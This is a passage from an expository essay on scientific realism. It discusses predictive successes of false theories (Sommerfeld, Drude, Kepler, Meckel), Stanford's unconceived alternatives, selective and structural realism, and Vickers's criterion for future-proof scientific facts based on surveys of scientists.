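Vickers also argues that a theorist could have reached hydrogen's energy levels from many starting points, so a wrong theory was more likely to get them right than it seems. This is true of Bohr's simpler formula, which is the same for circular and elliptical orbits, and with or without the missing halves. The argument is less convincing for the fine structure, because Schrödinger had a better picture of the electron than Sommerfeld and still got the wrong answer. Vickers replies that Schrödinger's equation was not the proper way to combine relativity with quantum mechanics. Even so, only some errors in a theory would have made the formula wrong, and nobody in 1916 could have said which ones.

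Sommerfeld's success was also narrower than the word "miracle" suggests. His formula gives the electron's possible energies but not which jumps between them occur. Between 1916 and 1926, physicists tried six versions of the theory that differed on which jumps were possible, and none fitted the spectrum perfectly. The theory also gave the wrong number of states at each energy. Dirac's theory isn't exact either. It gives two levels of hydrogen the same energy, but in 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that they differ by about a tenth of the *n* = 2 splitting.

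### Two errors of a hundred

Pizzochero has added a case in which the canceling is easier to follow. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. If you divide a metal's heat conductivity by its electrical conductivity and then by the temperature, you get nearly the same number for every metal, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz discovered the basic pattern in 1853, and nobody could explain it until 1900, when the German physicist Paul Drude proposed that electrons in a metal behave like the molecules of a gas. In his theory the number, called *L*, is

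$$L = \frac{m}{3ne^2T}\,v^2 c$$

Here *m* and *e* are the electron's mass and charge, *n* is the number of electrons per unit volume, *T* is the temperature, *v* is the electrons' typical speed, and *c* is their heat capacity, the heat they absorb for each degree of warming. Using the ordinary theory of gases for *v* and *c* gives an *L* of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is the right order of magnitude and the same for all metals.

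According to quantum mechanics, Drude's *v*² is about 100 times too small at room temperature and his *c* about 100 times too large. The errors roughly cancel because *L* depends on the product of *v*² and *c*. Correcting either one alone would have made his answer wrong by a factor of about 100. Pizzochero concludes that making a false theory truer can make its predictions worse, and that realists should take coincidence more seriously as an explanation of success.

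Pizzochero is right about the first point, but Drude's prediction was much less precise than Sommerfeld's. Pizzochero stresses that it differs from the measured value by less than 0.00000002, but the measured value is itself so small that the prediction was wrong by a factor of two. Drude's contemporaries saw a better match because a calculation error had doubled his result, and he published 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

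Errors that happen to cancel in one test seldom cancel in a different kind of test, and other measurements also exposed Drude's. With the heat capacity he gave his electrons, a typical metal should absorb about 50% more heat than an insulator for the same rise in temperature, but it doesn't. The voltage between the hot and cold ends of a metal depends on *c* but not on *v*, so the error in *c* isn't cancelled, and the theory's prediction is off by a factor of about 100.

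### Rivals nobody had thought of

Astronomers looking for Vulcan also considered a ring of small bodies near the sun, a bulge around the sun's middle, and a change to Newton's law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Better calculations of the moon's orbit later ruled this out. An astronomer who eliminated every option but one would still have been left with a wrong explanation, because nobody had considered curved spacetime.

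The American philosopher Kyle Stanford built an argument on failures of this kind in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because it is the best of those they have considered. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of a serious alternative that fitted their evidence about as well and that later scientists accepted. He closely studied nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's hypothesis that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive cells and build the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

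Laudan's argument is about theories, while Stanford's is about the scientists who think of them. A realist can reply to Laudan that quantum mechanics is a far better theory than caloric, but this doesn't answer Stanford unless physicists have also become better at imagining alternatives. In the terms used earlier, Stanford is arguing that the catch-all, the possibility that every theory on the list is false, deserves more credence than scientists usually give it. Refuting all but one of the theories on the list doesn't make the catch-all less probable relative to the theory that remains.

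The argument applies where scientists reason by elimination, and less where they can check a claim in some other way. His examples are also selected, much as Laudan's are. Historians notice an overlooked alternative only after someone finds it. If scientists in some field have already thought of the right theory, no later discovery will show that they did, so we can't tell how often scientists have succeeded.

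### Believing only the parts that did the work

As Alai (2021) explains in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered Laudan by giving up the idea that success supports a whole theory. On their view, called *selective* or *deployment realism*, a successful prediction supports only the assumptions scientists needed to derive it, and the rest of the theory can be false.

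Laplace's calculation fits this reply well. It assumed that a sound wave passes too quickly for heat to escape, which is approximately true. Psillos says the caloric fluid contributed nothing to the result. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang disputes this, because Laplace explained the warming of squeezed air by what happens to the fluid. They are partly answering different questions, since Laplace did use caloric, but someone else could have reached the same formula without it.

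Ptolemy's theory is harder to classify. Calculating where Mars will appear does not require a motionless earth, but the epicycle was essential to his method, and Mars does not travel on one. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, examine whether the parts of Ptolemy's theory that explain his success with Mars survive in Kepler's. They do if the epicycle counts as the earth's orbit in another form. But a realist in the year 1200 who believed in the parts of the theory that produced its predictions would have believed in epicycles.

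Timothy Lyons, who surveys challenges of this sort in *Scientific Realism*, has long argued that false assumptions themselves sometimes led to correct predictions. Kepler is one of his examples. Kepler thought that a force from the sun sweeps the planets around as the sun turns, so he predicted in 1609 that the sun spins in the direction in which the planets travel. Within a few years, astronomers saw sunspots moving across the sun in that direction. No such force exists, and without assuming one, Kepler had no reason to expect the sun to spin at all. He was right because the sun and planets formed from one rotating cloud, which he knew nothing about. He also estimated that the sun turns once in about three days, but it takes about 25, so he was right only about the direction, which a guess would have had a fair chance of getting right.

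Lyons thinks realists must defend every assumption that a scientist actually used. Alai replies that they need to defend only the essential ones, those for which no weaker claim would yield the same prediction. This answers the caloric case, but it is hard to know how far to weaken a claim. Drude's numbers for *v*² and *c* were both wrong, but he could have got the same result from the weaker claim that their product is about right. That claim is true, but it is hardly more than a restatement of the prediction. If realists always choose the weakest claim that yields the prediction, they end up believing only that the prediction came true, which nobody disputes.

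Lyons has settled for a position he calls Socratic, which holds that science seeks truth but doesn't claim that we are entitled to believe it has found it. *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft book chapter, is more hopeful, arguing that something like the realist's intuition is correct and that the long-standing difficulty has been stating it precisely.

### Do the equations outlast the things they describe?

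John Worrall suggested in 1989 that realists should believe in a theory's equations and be cautious about what the equations describe. His main example was Fresnel, whose bright spot had tested the wave theory of light. Fresnel also worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. For light that strikes the surface head-on, the share is

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

where *n* now stands for how much the material slows light. Ordinary glass has an *n* of about 1.5 and so reflects 4%. Fresnel got his equations by thinking about vibrations in an elastic ether. The same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields, which physicists kept after they gave up the ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, and he called this view *structural realism*.

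This explanation also fits Sommerfeld's formula, which passed into Dirac's theory unchanged. It fits most cases less well. Newton's equations survive in relativity only as approximations, and no equation survives from Kepler's sweeping force. Pizzochero doubts that structural realists can explain Drude's success, because quantum mechanics reverses how *v* and *c* depend on temperature. In Drude's theory *v* rises with temperature and *c* doesn't, but in fact *c* rises and *v* stays almost the same. Yet Pizzochero gets the modern value of *L* by putting the modern *v* and *c* into Drude's formula. So Drude's structure was partly right, but it gave a good answer only because his errors in *v* and *c* happened to offset each other.

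*Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) argues that optimists and pessimists can both be right. Physicists have repeatedly given up entities they once believed in, while keeping and refining what the paper calls a theory's *empirical structure*. Induction from this record therefore supports pessimism about entities and optimism about empirical structure, without contradiction. But this position requires less of a theory than Worrall's does, and many anti-realists could accept it.

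Stanford objects that scientists could not have made the separation at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists could not conceive of light waves without a medium, so advice to believe the equations and doubt the ether would have made no sense to them. Vickers answers that he is describing what scientists should have concluded, not what they did conclude. He adds that some physicists, such as Peter Debye, were growing skeptical of electron orbits before anyone had a replacement for them.

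He also recommends treating confidence as a matter of degree. Sommerfeld's success should have raised confidence in the orbits, but much more in the mathematical structure. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula has a 0.9 chance of matching the spectrum if the structure is right, with or without orbits, and a 0.01 chance if the structure is wrong.

| Claim | Credence before | Credence after |
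|---|---|---|
| Right structure, and electrons follow orbits | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Right structure, but no orbits | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Wrong structure | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Confidence in the structure rises from 0.20 to 0.96, while confidence in the orbits reaches only 0.48. Confidence in the orbits stays that low only if the physicist already took seriously the possibility that the structure was right but there were no orbits. A physicist who gave that possibility 0.01, and the version with orbits 0.19, would end up with 0.91 confidence in the orbits. Most physicists in 1916 probably had priors closer to these. So Vickers's advice works only if scientists have already thought of the alternative, and Stanford's point is that they often haven't.

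### Are today's theories better tested?

Realists can also say that Laudan's examples are out of date. According to Fahrbach's figures, mentioned earlier, at least 80% of all scientific work was done after 1950, and none of the theories discussed here was tested nearly as much as current theories have been.

The philosopher K. Brad Wray replied that people could have made this argument at almost any time. If scientific output doubles every 20 years, then about 80% of all the work ever done is always less than 47 years old. In 1900, five years before relativity, a physicist could have observed that most science had been done since the 1850s and that none of it had overturned Newton's mechanics.

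Wray is right that a large share of recent work proves nothing. But the total amount of testing has also grown, and more tests reveal more errors. Measurements of heat capacity revealed errors in Drude's theory. Bohr and Sommerfeld's old quantum theory failed for ordinary helium and for the effects of magnetic fields, and physicists had replaced it within about ten years of Sommerfeld's formula. Newton's theory lasted more than two centuries, and its errors were tiny in nearly every situation that people could measure at the time. This history suggests that any error in a theory that has survived modern testing is likely to be small or to appear only in untested conditions, but it doesn't suggest that the theory's account of what the world is made of will last.

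### Claims that nobody will overturn

In *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of a book, Vickers (2022) gives up on using predictions to identify which scientific claims will last, because false theories can also make correct predictions. In one of the book's examples, the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel held in 1811 that embryos pass through the adult forms of simpler animals, and predicted that mammal embryos would have gill slits. In 1825 Heinrich Rathke found such slits in pig embryos. Embryos don't in fact pass through the adult forms of other animals, but Meckel's prediction came true because related species share ancestors and so look alike early in development.

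Judging the evidence directly is no easier. *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, a discussion of the proposal, explains that the evidence for an important claim is often too vast and specialized for any single scientist to master. Vickers therefore looks at the scientists instead. He calls a claim *future-proof* if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would describe it as a scientific fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. One of his examples is that South America split from Africa between 120 and 160 million years ago. He thinks the asteroid explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction is approaching this standard but hasn't met it yet.

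Nobody polled scientists before the twentieth century, so Vickers has to reconstruct past opinion, and some cases seem to count against his view. In 1884 the British physicist Lord Kelvin said that one thing physicists were sure of was "the reality and substantiality of the luminiferous ether", and few of his colleagues would have disagreed. Vickers answers that about 99% of classical physicists were men, so their community wasn't diverse enough to count. He admits that this may look like an evasion. His answer would be more convincing if he could show that a more diverse group of physicists would have doubted the ether. It also excludes most of the history of science from the test, which makes a perfect record less impressive.

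The 95% threshold is hard to measure even today. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries in June 2023 to ask whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed. Physicists agreed about as often as the others, so ignorance of medicine doesn't explain the shortfall. The team suggests that some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, that some enjoy being contrary, and that a few may have clicked "strongly disagree" because it was the first option.

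This doesn't refute the criterion, which Vickers offers as sufficient for a claim to be safe, but not necessary. But agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through the survey and fell below the threshold after a reminder email brought in more replies. If a reminder can move a claim across the threshold, the survey isn't precise enough to apply it. *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation* reports that the polling network, now called C-SCOPE, has provisional agreements with more than 80 institutions for 2024–27, so it should be able to show how much results depend on wording and timing.

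Hyde, Harting and Hawley (2025), reviewing the book, call its goal ambitious. Its most ambitious claim is that these facts will last as long as science does. As Laplace's rule showed, a record of past survival is much better evidence about the next few decades than about all of the future. The criterion is most believable for claims that scientists can now check more directly than their predecessors could. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers gives the example of continental drift. Many geologists once dismissed it, later ones accepted it on indirect evidence, and researchers have since measured the continents moving.
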